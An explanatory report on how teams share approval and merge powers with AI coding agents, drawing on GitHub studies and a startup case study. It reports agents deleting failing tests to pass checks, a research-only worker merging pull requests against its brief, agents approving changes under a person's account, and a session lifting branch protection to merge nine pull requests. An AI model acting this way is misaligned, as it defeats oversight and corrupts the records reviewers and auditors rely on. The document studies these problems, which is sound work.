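# Who approves and merges code written by AI agents: how software teams divide direction, veto and merge rights

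## How a code change is approved, and which powers can be given to an agent

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step programming tasks by reading files, editing code, running tests and proposing changes. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose work it does. Programmers have long used code review, in which somebody other than the author reads a change before the team merges it into the shared code. Teams assumed that people would both write and review the changes. Agents can now do either, so each team has to decide which steps still need a person's approval.

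### From request to live product

Suppose an online shop prints invoice dates as 03/04/2026, which some customers read as March and others as April. Customer support asks for the month in words. A programmer or an agent takes the request and creates a branch, a parallel version of the code that the author can edit without changing the main one. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, recommends saving the work in commits, each ideally a single self-contained edit that the team can later undo without undoing the others.

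When the edit is ready, the author opens a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), which is a proposal to bring the branch into the main code, with a summary of the change and the problem it solves. Automated checks then build the software and run its tests. A reviewer reads the altered lines, then comments, approves or asks for changes, and the author responds with further commits. Somebody then merges the pull request (Meta calls this landing), which makes the change part of the main code. After that, the team or a script deploys the new version by putting it on the servers that customers use. If deployment follows a merge automatically, the merge is the last point at which anyone can stop the new invoice before a customer receives it.

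A merge gate turns this custom into a rule by enforcing conditions that a change must meet before it can merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions a team can choose from. The team can require a certain number of approvals, which are recorded reviews consenting to the change, and can require that one come from the code owner, the person or team responsible for the affected files. It can also set required checks, which are automated tests that must pass before a merge, and require a successful deployment to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system.

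The approval rules have gaps that matter more once agents have accounts. By default, the rules do not apply to administrators. A required check that the system skipped counts as passed, and any person or program with write permission can set a check's result unless the team ties that check to a specific app. Unless the team turns on a setting that cancels stale approvals, an approval also remains valid when the author adds commits after the review. An agent running on an administrator's credentials inherits all these exemptions. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents, when tests fail, delete the tests or change the command so that a failure no longer counts, and it advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks.

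### Direction, veto and merge

The invoice example involves three powers. The direction right is the power to decide what the team builds or changes. The veto right is the power to stop a proposed change, and the merge right is the power to accept one into the shared codebase. A person or an agent can hold any of these rights without holding the others.

| Right | A person holds it | An agent holds it |
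|---|---|---|
| Direction | Customer support asks for the month in words, and a manager agrees | The agent notices complaints about dates in the support inbox and starts the change unasked |
| Veto | A colleague sees that the new format breaks the German invoices and blocks the pull request | A reviewing agent finds the same fault, and its objection blocks the merge until someone fixes the code or overrules it |
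| Merge | The colleague decides that the change is ready and merges it | An agent decides that the change is ready and merges it without waiting for a person |

The strength of a veto depends on the rules for overruling it. If an administrator requests changes on a GitHub pull request, it can't merge until that administrator approves. But if the administrator is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the team has restricted who may do so. An AI reviewer that can comment but can't block a merge has no veto. A veto is also weaker than a required approval, because the invoice change can merge if colleagues who may only object stay silent, whereas it must wait for a busy reviewer whose approval is required.

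Approving a change is also different from being responsible for it. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, use "endorsement" for the clear acceptance of a particular pull request and "accountability" for responsibility for the code once it is in the codebase. If the invoice change merges automatically after passing its tests, nobody has endorsed it, but the shop is still accountable to its customers for a correct invoice. An agent can endorse a change but can't answer to a customer or a court, so when an agent takes over approval, people who may never have seen the change remain accountable for it.

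The account that carried out a merge does not reliably show who decided on it. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets every condition, and the log then names a bot. Chung and Hassan traced all 54 merges made by a bot or agent account in their sample of agent-related pull requests. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review first, so the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided on some of these itself, but a person may equally have set up automatic merging or waived the rules that day, and the logs do not distinguish these cases. The log can also attribute an agent's actions to a person, when the agent works through that person's account.

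### A scale for these arrangements

Engineers had a vocabulary for such arrangements long before coding agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised ten levels of automation while studying remote-controlled underwater robots in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints a condensed version. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, it offers options, from a complete set down to a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7, it acts and then must inform the human. At level 8, it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9, only if it decides to. At level 10, it ignores the human.

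A level 5 agent would merge the invoice change after a colleague approves. A level 6 agent would announce that it will merge at noon tomorrow unless someone objects, and a level 7 agent would merge at once and post a note to the team. Chung and Hassan use the scale for coding tools but describe level 6 and above as autonomous execution. That description leaves out the veto window that defines level 6, which matters most to a team deciding whether silence should count as consent.

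Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original table covered a "single elemental decisive step", a limit that later users often forget. Even the invoice change involves several such steps. An agent might choose the wording of the date at level 7 and merge at level 5, so assigning a team one overall level makes little sense. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher number always means more power for the machine. If the computer filters the options and the human cannot otherwise learn what they were, the filtering may matter more than the choice. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary of a pull request is in that position, although the arrangement counts as level 5 on the scale.

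### Four trust models

A trust model is the rule a principal uses to decide what an agent may do without asking. In the simplest one, the agent is a tool that uses its principal's account. It can do whatever that person can, and its commits, comments and approvals appear under that person's name.

A team can instead treat the agent the way open-source projects treat an untrusted outside contributor. The agent may propose changes from its own copy of the code but has no permission to write to the project's copy. A maintainer, a person with authority over what the project accepts, decides whether to take each change.

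In a third model, the agent is a junior colleague with its own named account. It opens branches and pull requests and responds to review, but people hold the merge right. Chung and Hassan use the phrase "junior teammate" for agents that do much of the work but have almost none of the authority to merge.

The separate account makes the record clearer, but it can weaken a rule meant to bring in a second person. One optional GitHub setting requires somebody other than the person who pushed the latest commits to approve them. If the agent pushed them, the developer who instructed it may count as somebody else and be able to approve a change they commissioned, unless the platform links the two accounts. This is common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person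 to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for pull requests by people was 21.5 per cent.

The last model treats the agent as a worker whose powers grow with its record. After enough sound changes of one kind, it may merge that kind on its own. Chung and Hassan recommend a similar approach, which they call graduated trust, but theirs depends on the change rather than the agent's history. Low-risk, well-tested changes merge automatically, and risky ones need human approval. An agent's record is harder to use than a colleague's. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that a reviewer can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's competence is uneven and varies by chance. Fifty good date fixes may therefore reveal little about how the agent will handle tax.

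### What review has been for, and why agents strain it

Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan at IBM described a structured process, built around group meetings, for finding defects. Lighter reviews have since replaced it, but programmers still give finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 per cent ranked finding defects first. Of the 570 review comments they classified, only 14 per cent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 per cent proposed improvements such as more readable code. Review at Microsoft found fewer deep defects than programmers hoped, although these counts don't measure the value of each comment, and catching one security flaw in time may justify many remarks about naming.

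Review also taught reviewers about parts of the code they had not written, and taught authors the team's conventions. Managers valued it too because nobody could alter the product in secret. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that, according to the early employee who introduced the practice at Google, its main purpose there was to make programmers write code that others could understand. Google required approval from an owner of the affected files and from someone qualified to judge "readability", roughly whether the code followed the company's conventions, though one reviewer could usually meet both requirements. Of 44 engineers who answered a survey about a recent review, two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

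Review also affects who is responsible for the code. In interviews for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described peer review as a kind of social contract that makes the whole team responsible for code quality. When a language model reviewed the code, the team no longer shared that responsibility, which rested instead on the individual engineer's own professional standards.

All of this depended on a rough balance between writing and reviewing code. In Google's logs from 2014 to 2016, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median change touched 24 lines. GitHub says one developer can now start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. If each session produced one pull request, a reviewer working at the old Google pace would need three weeks to review them all. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub already involve an agent, and Meta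 and Anthropic have both changed how they review code because the volume has grown so steeply.

Volume is only part of the strain on reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues built a causal theory from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, and in those accounts overloaded reviewers begin to skim. Agents' code also tends to look clean and idiomatic, which makes reviewers less careful, and it often arrives with no recoverable reason for the change. Understanding a change, and above all the reason for it, was already the main challenge for the programmers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed, who often walked over to ask the author. The theory rests on what practitioners report, though, and Agarwal and colleagues' own measurements do not show a steady collapse in review. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per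 cent by early 2026, roughly the rate for people's own pull requests, although a recorded review may still be shallow.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) draws the most radical conclusion, that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, and that compulsory human review of agents' code offers only the appearance of assurance while the queue grows. The paper argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. It somewhat overstates the time spent on review. Monperrus cites the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues for the claim that developers spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, but they measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, about 8 per cent of a forty-hour week. Monperrus also concedes that an agent may miss the faults that a related model tends to write, and proposes that several independent agents, preferably built on different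 models, should have to agree. Each would need a cryptographically signed identity so the record shows which agent approved what.

Monperrus's goals of review are finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The more serious gap in this list is responsibility, which Monperrus treats as an exception by keeping human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample want a similar division, in which people sign off on material changes and routine ones pass through automated checks. Somebody must then decide which changes are routine, and a team can give that decision to an agent too.

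## Public GitHub projects: who starts and who merges agents' changes

Public projects on GitHub give the widest view of how people share this work with agents, because anyone can see which accounts opened, discussed and merged a pull request. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, counts 930,292 pull requests in the full release, across 116,211 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Most studies use a smaller set with fuller records, which has 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in 2,807 repositories, each starred by more than 100 GitHub users. Codex produced about two-thirds of these pull requests, so an average over the whole set mostly describes Codex. Projects that ban agents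 do not appear in the data.

### Six combinations of starting and merging

For each of the 29,585 pull requests in this set that had been merged or closed, Chung and Hassan recorded which account made the first commit and which account, if any, merged the change. They grouped general automation, such as the bot that runs GitHub's workflows, with the coding agents. Either a person or an automated account could make the first commit, and a person, an automated account or no one could merge the change, which gives six scenarios.

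| First commit | A person's account merged it | A bot or agent account merged it | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an agent's account | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2: 14 pull requests | Scenario 3 |
| From a person's account | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5: 40 pull requests | Scenario 6 |

The tools differ sharply in who starts a pull request but hardly in who merges it. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, an agent's account made the first commit in at least 96 per cent of pull requests. With Codex and Claude Code, a person's account did so in at least 95.6 per cent. Chung and Hassan call the first group collaborators and the second assistants. Automation both started and merged the change (Scenario 2) in under 0.1 per cent of the sample. Nine of those 14 cases came from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, which is about one in every 930 of their pull requests.

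Chung and Hassan say that 94 per cent of their data comes from the second and third quarters of 2025, although the quarterly shares they list add up to 92 per cent. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the rarity of automated merges in mid-2025 is weak evidence of what teams allow now. The sample also leaves out 42 per cent of Copilot's pull requests, mostly because the data collection stopped after 30 events and missed the end of long discussions. It therefore underrepresents the changes that people argued over most.

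### Who gives the agent its task

A person may have chosen the work even when an agent makes the first commit. If the manager of the invoice shop assigns the request about dates to Copilot, Copilot commits from its own account and the change counts as agent-initiated. If the manager types the same request into Codex, the change counts as human-initiated, because Codex commits under the developer's login. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of Codex's commits carry any mark of the agent.

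Codex supplied 20,857 of the 21,195 pull requests in the assistant group, so the division between collaborators and assistants largely separates tools that sign their commits from one that does not. Chung and Hassan interpret this division as a difference in who leads the work. The log cannot support that interpretation for Codex, because it records the same thing whether a developer wrote a one-sentence prompt or directed every edit.

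Russo came closer to measuring who holds the direction right by looking for the person who launched each agent, in 317 repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, this was the owner of the account that opened the pull request. For Copilot and Devin, it was the person who assigned the task or filed the request, where the records named one. This method identified a launcher for 80 per cent of agents' pull requests, and nearly all the rest were Devin's. Where the launcher was known, it was usually someone already involved in the project. Owners or members launched 43.8 per cent of all agents' pull requests, collaborators and other contributors 32.1 per cent, and outsiders 3.7 per cent.

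Few of these projects had a written policy on whether and how to accept agents' contributions. Russo found one in only seven of 316 repositories, although 169 had a file of standing instructions for agents.

### Who merges the result

Human accounts made more than 99.7 per cent of the merges in Chung and Hassan's sample. Bot or agent accounts made the other 54, of which 21 had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat those 21, or 0.07 per cent of the sample, as an upper bound on the merges that agents decided on their own.

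That bound holds only for merges under a bot's name, and an outsider can't tell how often an agent merged through its developer's account. The project's merge rules would help show whether a person had set up automatic merging, but only administrators can see them on GitHub. *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that even a full record of an agent's commands shows only that the agent issued them, not who decided that it should.

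The logs are better evidence of whether a second account took part. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests, against 57.6 per cent of people's. They warn that it is risky for one entity, especially an AI agent, to both write and merge a change. However, bots performed so few merges in this dataset that the shared account must nearly always belong to a developer. In mid-2025, developers commonly launched an agent and then merged its work from the same account, or let the agent do so.

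Pull requests that agents open from their own accounts are less likely than people's to merge without approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, compares agents' and people's pull requests in five repositories where almost all the agents' work came from Devin. Somebody other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 53 per cent of the people's. Of the approved pull requests, 95 per cent of the agents' and 96 per cent of the people's merged. Without approval, 12 per cent of the agents' merged, compared with 61 per cent of the people's. When people's unapproved pull requests merged, the author merged them in 88 per cent of cases.

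Agents' pull requests merged less often than people's in all five repositories. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data between systems, the gap came almost entirely from authors who merged their own work. Authors with merge rights rarely needed approval there. Other people approved only 17 of the 162 pull requests that people wrote, yet 152 merged. Agents lacked merge rights, and few of their 169 pull requests merged without approval. Of the 72 that were approved, 63 merged, compared with 8 of the 97 that were not.

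Poor quality may also explain why nobody merged some of the unapproved agent changes. One pair of cases in the crewAI repository makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The same code deletion was merged when a person submitted it but stalled at approval when it came from a bot account.

### How often a person reviews the change

Many of these changes merged with no recorded review. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5 per cent of Codex's pull requests, about 16,000, went straight from the first commits to a merge, compared with 37.6 per cent for Claude Code and 34.6 per cent for Cursor. Copilot sent 90.3 per cent of its pull requests into review, but a request for review counted even if nobody answered it. In 34 repositories that used tools from both groups, the contrast in review partly reversed, which suggests that the projects' own rules and habits account for some of the difference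 between tools.

Russo calculates that 57.7 per cent of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6 per cent of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no review or comment, against 2.9 per cent of people's. Six minutes may be enough to review a small change, and a developer may have read the code in the agent's own window before the pull request existed, which GitHub does not record.

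In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined who reviews agents' pull requests. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.4 per cent had no recorded review, 22.7 per cent were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9 per cent had a person take part in the review. They had to count approvals without comments as no review, so the true share read by a person is higher by an unknown amount.

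The low figure is weaker evidence about attitudes to agents than it seems, because agents' changes went unreviewed mainly in projects where review was rare. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories, a person took part in 30.1 per cent of the agents' and 30.8 per cent of the people's. Similarly, in Russo's model, roughly four-fifths of the variation in whether an agent's pull request drew any review or comment lay between repositories, and the rest lay between pull requests in the same repository.

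On agents' pull requests, 25.9 per cent of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error or rerun the tests, compared with 1.6 per cent on people's pull requests. A reviewer who gives such instructions is directing the work as well as judging it, and a simple count of comments doesn't separate the two.

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, found only one human participant in 88.7 per cent of pull requests by Codex, Copilot and Claude Code. Participants include anyone who merged or closed the pull request, so the figure does not show how many people read the change closely. Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026) that 81.2 per cent of pull requests with one reviewer were merged, compared with 80.3 per cent of those with several people. The rates are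 similar, but the comparison is loose because lone developers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes.

### Newer counts, and why they disagree

Newer figures on merges without a human reviewer range from about one in eight to more than half, mainly because the studies define a reviewer differently. Agarwal and colleagues counted any person who took part, including the developer who ran the agent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author. They studied the public repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with notable AI projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), part of an online index of agents' activity on GitHub, also excluded the author and gave a figure of 44.3 per cent for 230 merged changes. Amplifying's *Autonomy*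 (2026) updates that figure with 268 later changes.

| Source | Period | Who counts as a human reviewer | Agents' changes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues (merged or not) | December 2024 to July 2025 | Any person who left a review comment | 84 per cent |
| Agarwal and colleagues | February 2026 | Any person, including the one who ran the agent | About 12 per cent |
| Bodkin and colleagues | October 2025 to June 2026 | A person other than the author, in a formal review | About 28 per cent |
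| Amplifying | May to June 2026 | A person other than the author | 44.3 per cent |
| Amplifying | July to August 2026 | A person other than the author | 54.5 per cent |

The 44.3 per cent figure is not very reliable. With 230 pull requests, chance alone could move it by about six points either way. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, the headline figure covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, a low bar that a project with one active developer can pass. Amplifying does not publish its search queries, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

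The later sample takes at most 120 pull requests from each agent, however many the agent produces, so the overall rate depends on which agents it includes. Amplifying added ZCode between the two counts, and humans reviewed only 13.3 per cent of ZCode's changes, which may explain part of the rise to 54.5 per cent.

The definition also affects the tools unequally. If Copilot opens a pull request from its bot account, the developer who assigned the task can count as an independent reviewer. If Codex opens one from the developer's account, that developer is the author and can't. In the August figures, the rate of human review was 79.5 per cent for Copilot and 32 per cent for Codex. Accounts don't fully explain the difference, since Devin also has its own account and its rate was also 32 per cent. Developers who merge an agent's work without a colleague's review also produce a high merge rate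 with little review, so those figures don't show that "the agent self-merges", as Amplifying's note claims.

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, averaged across projects, 75 per cent of agents' merged changes involved nobody except the pull request's author or the developer behind the agent, against 52 per cent of people's. If that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, the agents' figure falls to about 35 per cent, below the figure for people. Projects also seem to choose which of agents' changes to leave unreviewed. No human reviewer looked at 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests, 41 per cent of their reorganisations of existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type.

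The most recent large sample, from Bodkin and colleagues, covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter up to June 2026, but only from organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with a trace of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people may be responsible for it. The review rate fell most among 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, dropping below 30 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, so some may run ordinary automation rather than coding agents.

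Their data also suggest that reviews have become less thorough. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level on changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent on other changes. Reviewers can give each line less attention even when a project still requires approval for every change.

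### What happened after the merge

If people merged agents' changes too readily, those changes should need fixing more often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people, all from the same popular repositories, and looked for later fixes. A candidate fix had to merge within 30 days and change at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged a sample of the candidates and a language model judged the rest, marking a fix as verified only if it corrected something the original change had introduced. A researcher then checked a sample of the fixes the model had verified and confirmed 90 per cent of them.

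The central comparison uses fewer changes than the headline totals because both groups needed a full 30 days of follow-up in the same period. Among these, 74 of 2,012 merged agent changes (3.68 per cent) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 merged human changes (2.34 per cent). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.10 to 2.39, so the odds could be slightly higher or more than twice as high.

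Agents also opened most of the verified fixes to agents' changes. The same agent that made the change opened 69.6 per cent of them, people opened 27.4 per cent, and other agents opened the rest. "The same agent" means the same product, so a new Codex session that fixed an earlier session's work counts. The records do not show who noticed the fault. If a developer spotted a fault and told Codex to fix it, the fix would be counted as Codex correcting its own mistake.

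It is harder to tell whether the people who merged these changes decided badly, because the study did not match agents' and people's changes by size or difficulty, and a fix may correct anything from a misplaced comma to a lost payment. Developers who work with agents may also prefer to merge early and repair later, which can be a reasonable choice when a repair takes minutes. On the other hand, the study undercounts faults because it leaves out any that nobody found within 30 days. It also has no data on the changes that people refused, so it can't show how many failures the veto prevented.

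It also doesn't show that more review would have helped. Across all repositories, the agent changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and drawn slightly fewer comments. Within a single repository, however, a change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and time in review made no detectable difference. The most likely reason is that difficult changes draw more discussion and contain more faults. To separate the effect of review from that of difficulty, researchers would have to compare similar changes with and without review, or ask maintainers whether they would accept the code, as the evaluation organisation METR (2026) did with agents' code that had passed its tests.

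## Bashi AI: approvals that an agent submitted under a person's name

Public logs can't show how often an agent approves or merges through a developer's account, because GitHub records the developer either way. Adam Manji could investigate this at Bashi AI, where he is technical lead. The London startup makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for the analysts who make the lending decision. For *Who Approved This?*, written in October 2026, Manji compared GitHub's records of the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October with saved transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The transcripts show which commands the agent issued in each session, which is a single run with its own instructions.

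The study covers one repository and three engineers, and Manji was investigating his own conduct. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to report and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Most of the findings are awkward for him, so he probably wasn't trying to flatter the company. But outsiders can't fully check his account because client confidentiality keeps the code and transcripts private.

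### The approval rule and the audit behind it

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a service provider's controls, because prospective clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets out the audit criteria in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), which cover security, confidentiality, privacy and two related areas. Under criterion CC8.1, on change management, a company should authorise, test, approve and document its changes, but it can choose the controls. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, lists six controls under CC8.1. One requires review and approval before a change reaches the live system, and another restricts who can put it there. None specifies that the reviewer must be someone other than the author.

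The guidance that accompanies the criteria goes further. In 2022, the AICPA added a passage encouraging companies to separate these duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work, according to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a summary by the accounting firm Wolf & Company.

Separation of duties is the principle that no user should have enough power to misuse a system alone. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives the example of a payroll office, where the person who authorises a paycheck shouldn't also be able to prepare it. One way to enforce this principle is the two-person rule, which lets any authorised user take the first step and any other authorised user take the second. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a colleague has a chance to catch mistakes.

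Bashi adopted a two-person rule for code. A change could enter the main branch, and a release could go to production, only through a pull request that had passed a required check and that someone other than the author had approved. Bashi planned to give its auditor the approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. But GitHub enforces such a rule by comparing accounts, so the evidence depends on the assumption that each account represents one person.

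### Four kinds of session, one account

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel and gave them four roles. An orchestrator tracked work in progress, wrote instructions for other sessions, combined their results and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed pull requests before approval, drafted messages for Manji and submitted approvals. Each lane session handled one piece of work, such as a feature. Workers were short-lived agents that another session started for a single step. Every session began with a written brief and ended with a written hand-off.

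Bashi's agents had the duties of several colleagues, but none had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions all used his login, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the settings that enforced the gate. The two engineers also wrote code with agents, which used the engineers' accounts.

Suppose an engineer's agent at Bashi had written the invoice change from the first section. The project-management session would read it, confirm that the checks had passed on the latest version and approve it from Manji's account. The orchestrator would then merge it from the same account. GitHub would show the engineer as the author and Manji, the technical lead, as the person who approved and merged the change, even if Manji had not looked at it.

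Manji intended this workflow, and it had advantages. A person can make a decision and leave an agent to record it. The agents also did some of the clerical work more strictly than a busy person might. Of their 88 approval commands, 57 went through a script that approved a change only if every check had passed on the exact version under review. The merge script then brought the change up to date with the main branch and waited for the required check to pass again. In the last three weeks of the study, the repository took in about 129 merges a week, including dependency updates, and few people would want to handle that many by hand.

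Manji used the same route for two different purposes and kept no record of which was which. Sometimes he decided to accept a change himself and had a session pass on the decision. At other times he left the decision to a session, with instructions to look for faults.

### Who submitted the approvals

Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests, or 84 per cent, to agents. Only 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. The other 428 came from Manji's account without a marker, and he inferred that agents had opened them. The transcripts support this inference, as they contain the opening command for 330 of the 342 he could check. Anyone counting agents' pull requests by the markers in public logs would have found only about a third of those he links to agents.

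Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September. The remaining transcripts covered the whole period from 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule. During that period his account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and agent sessions submitted every approval. His account also made 317 of the 332 merges, excluding those of the bot that updates third-party packages. Sessions or their scripts carried out 310 of the 317, and Manji found no command for the other seven. He checked a random sample of 30 matches by hand, and 29 were right.

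From 3 October, the team left enforcement of the rule on. Over the next two weeks it merged 263 changes into the main branch, again excluding the dependency bot's. Every one had a passing check and a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, or 27 per cent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

| Account that opened the pull request | Whose approval the merge rested on | Merges |
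|---|---|---|
| Manji's, used by his agents | An engineer's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's, with signs of agent work | Manji's account, used by an agent | 57 |
| An engineer's, without such signs | Manji's account, used by an agent | 14 |

All 71 are among the engineers' own pull requests, of which there were only 78. The other engineer could have approved all 78 but approved only seven. In 57 of the 71, there are signs that an agent also helped the engineer build the change. GitHub shows these as one colleague checking another's work, although a second agent submitted the approval.

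Manji may have read and accepted many of the 71 changes himself, but GitHub and the transcripts don't show which ones he delegated. A person may not have read all of the other 192 either, since one of the engineers reports using agents to review, and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers.

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to sample from the changes in production and to mistake the agent's approvals for Manji's own. He proposes that a company in this position disclose how agents submit approvals and keep a separate record that a person with authority made each decision.

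Even before agents arrived, an approval was weak evidence of careful review, since a colleague could approve code without reading it. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contract terms that govern them. GitHub's terms, for example, make individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating an AI feature's output before they use it, but Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether a user had done so. An approval shows that a party with authority acted, but not what that party understood. Bashi's approvals don't even show whether a person took part, which a two-person rule is supposed to establish.

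### Testing the gate merge by merge

Manji also checked whether the gate had worked, rather than assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each merge, he looked for two things in the records. First, someone other than the author had to have approved the final version before the merge, and that approval had to be the reviewer's latest and still in force. Second, the latest run of the required check on that version had to have started, finished and passed before the merge.

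On a branch where GitHub enforces both conditions, every merge should pass the test, so the test finds merges that avoided enforcement. It needs only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for the 786 pull requests. The results below exclude the dependency bot.

| Period | Merges | Final version approved in time | Check passed in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26 per cent) |
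| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69 per cent) |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98 per cent) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100 per cent) |

The figure for the setup period is low mostly because no rule stopped administrators from merging without approval. Of the 391 merges, 264 had no approval from anyone but the author. Tests were already routine, however, and only 12 merges lacked a passing check.

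In the transition period, 18 merges failed the test. One went into a working branch that the rule did not cover, and the other 17 broke the rule. The team approved 13 of those afterwards and never approved the other four. All but one happened under a recorded emergency procedure while Bashi was fixing a security problem. CC8.1 provides for emergency changes, and Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under such a procedure differently from no approval.

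The perfect result on the main branch covers only two weeks. The test passed all 71 merges for which nobody can identify who made the decision, because it can establish that two accounts took part in the right order but not who was using them.

### When written rules and shared credentials failed

On 19 August, a session started a worker to do research, with explicit instructions to report back and take no action. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Manji's team learned of this from a routine query, not from the worker's report. Branch protection now blocks unapproved merges into main. But a session whose brief forbids it to merge can still merge an approved change, because its account has merge rights.

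The team turned corrections like this into standing rules, saved in files for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 of them between 21 September and 8 October. A technical mechanism fully enforced three and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 existed only as text. The exact split is uncertain because a language model helped classify the rules and nobody repeated the classification. These counts do not show how often agents broke the rules.

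*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) provides better evidence on obedience. It tested agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents working unaided opened the project's policy file in only 3.5 per cent of 347 runs. Every agent complied when told to run extra checks or disclose the use of AI. Rules that called for restraint were much less effective, even when perfectly clear, and stronger models did no better. The paper's explanation is that an extra check adds a step to work the agent has already done, whereas restraint requires the agent to abandon the task it is trying to finish. Bashi's research-only brief called for restraint, so the incident fits this pattern, although a single incident can't confirm it.

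A rule in the platform's settings is stronger than a written instruction unless the agent can change the settings. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its workers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. During the following week's security work, agents repeatedly suspended enforcement for a single merge and then immediately restored it. Every change to the protection settings in the transcripts came from an agent session, but the transcripts would not show changes a person made through GitHub's website.

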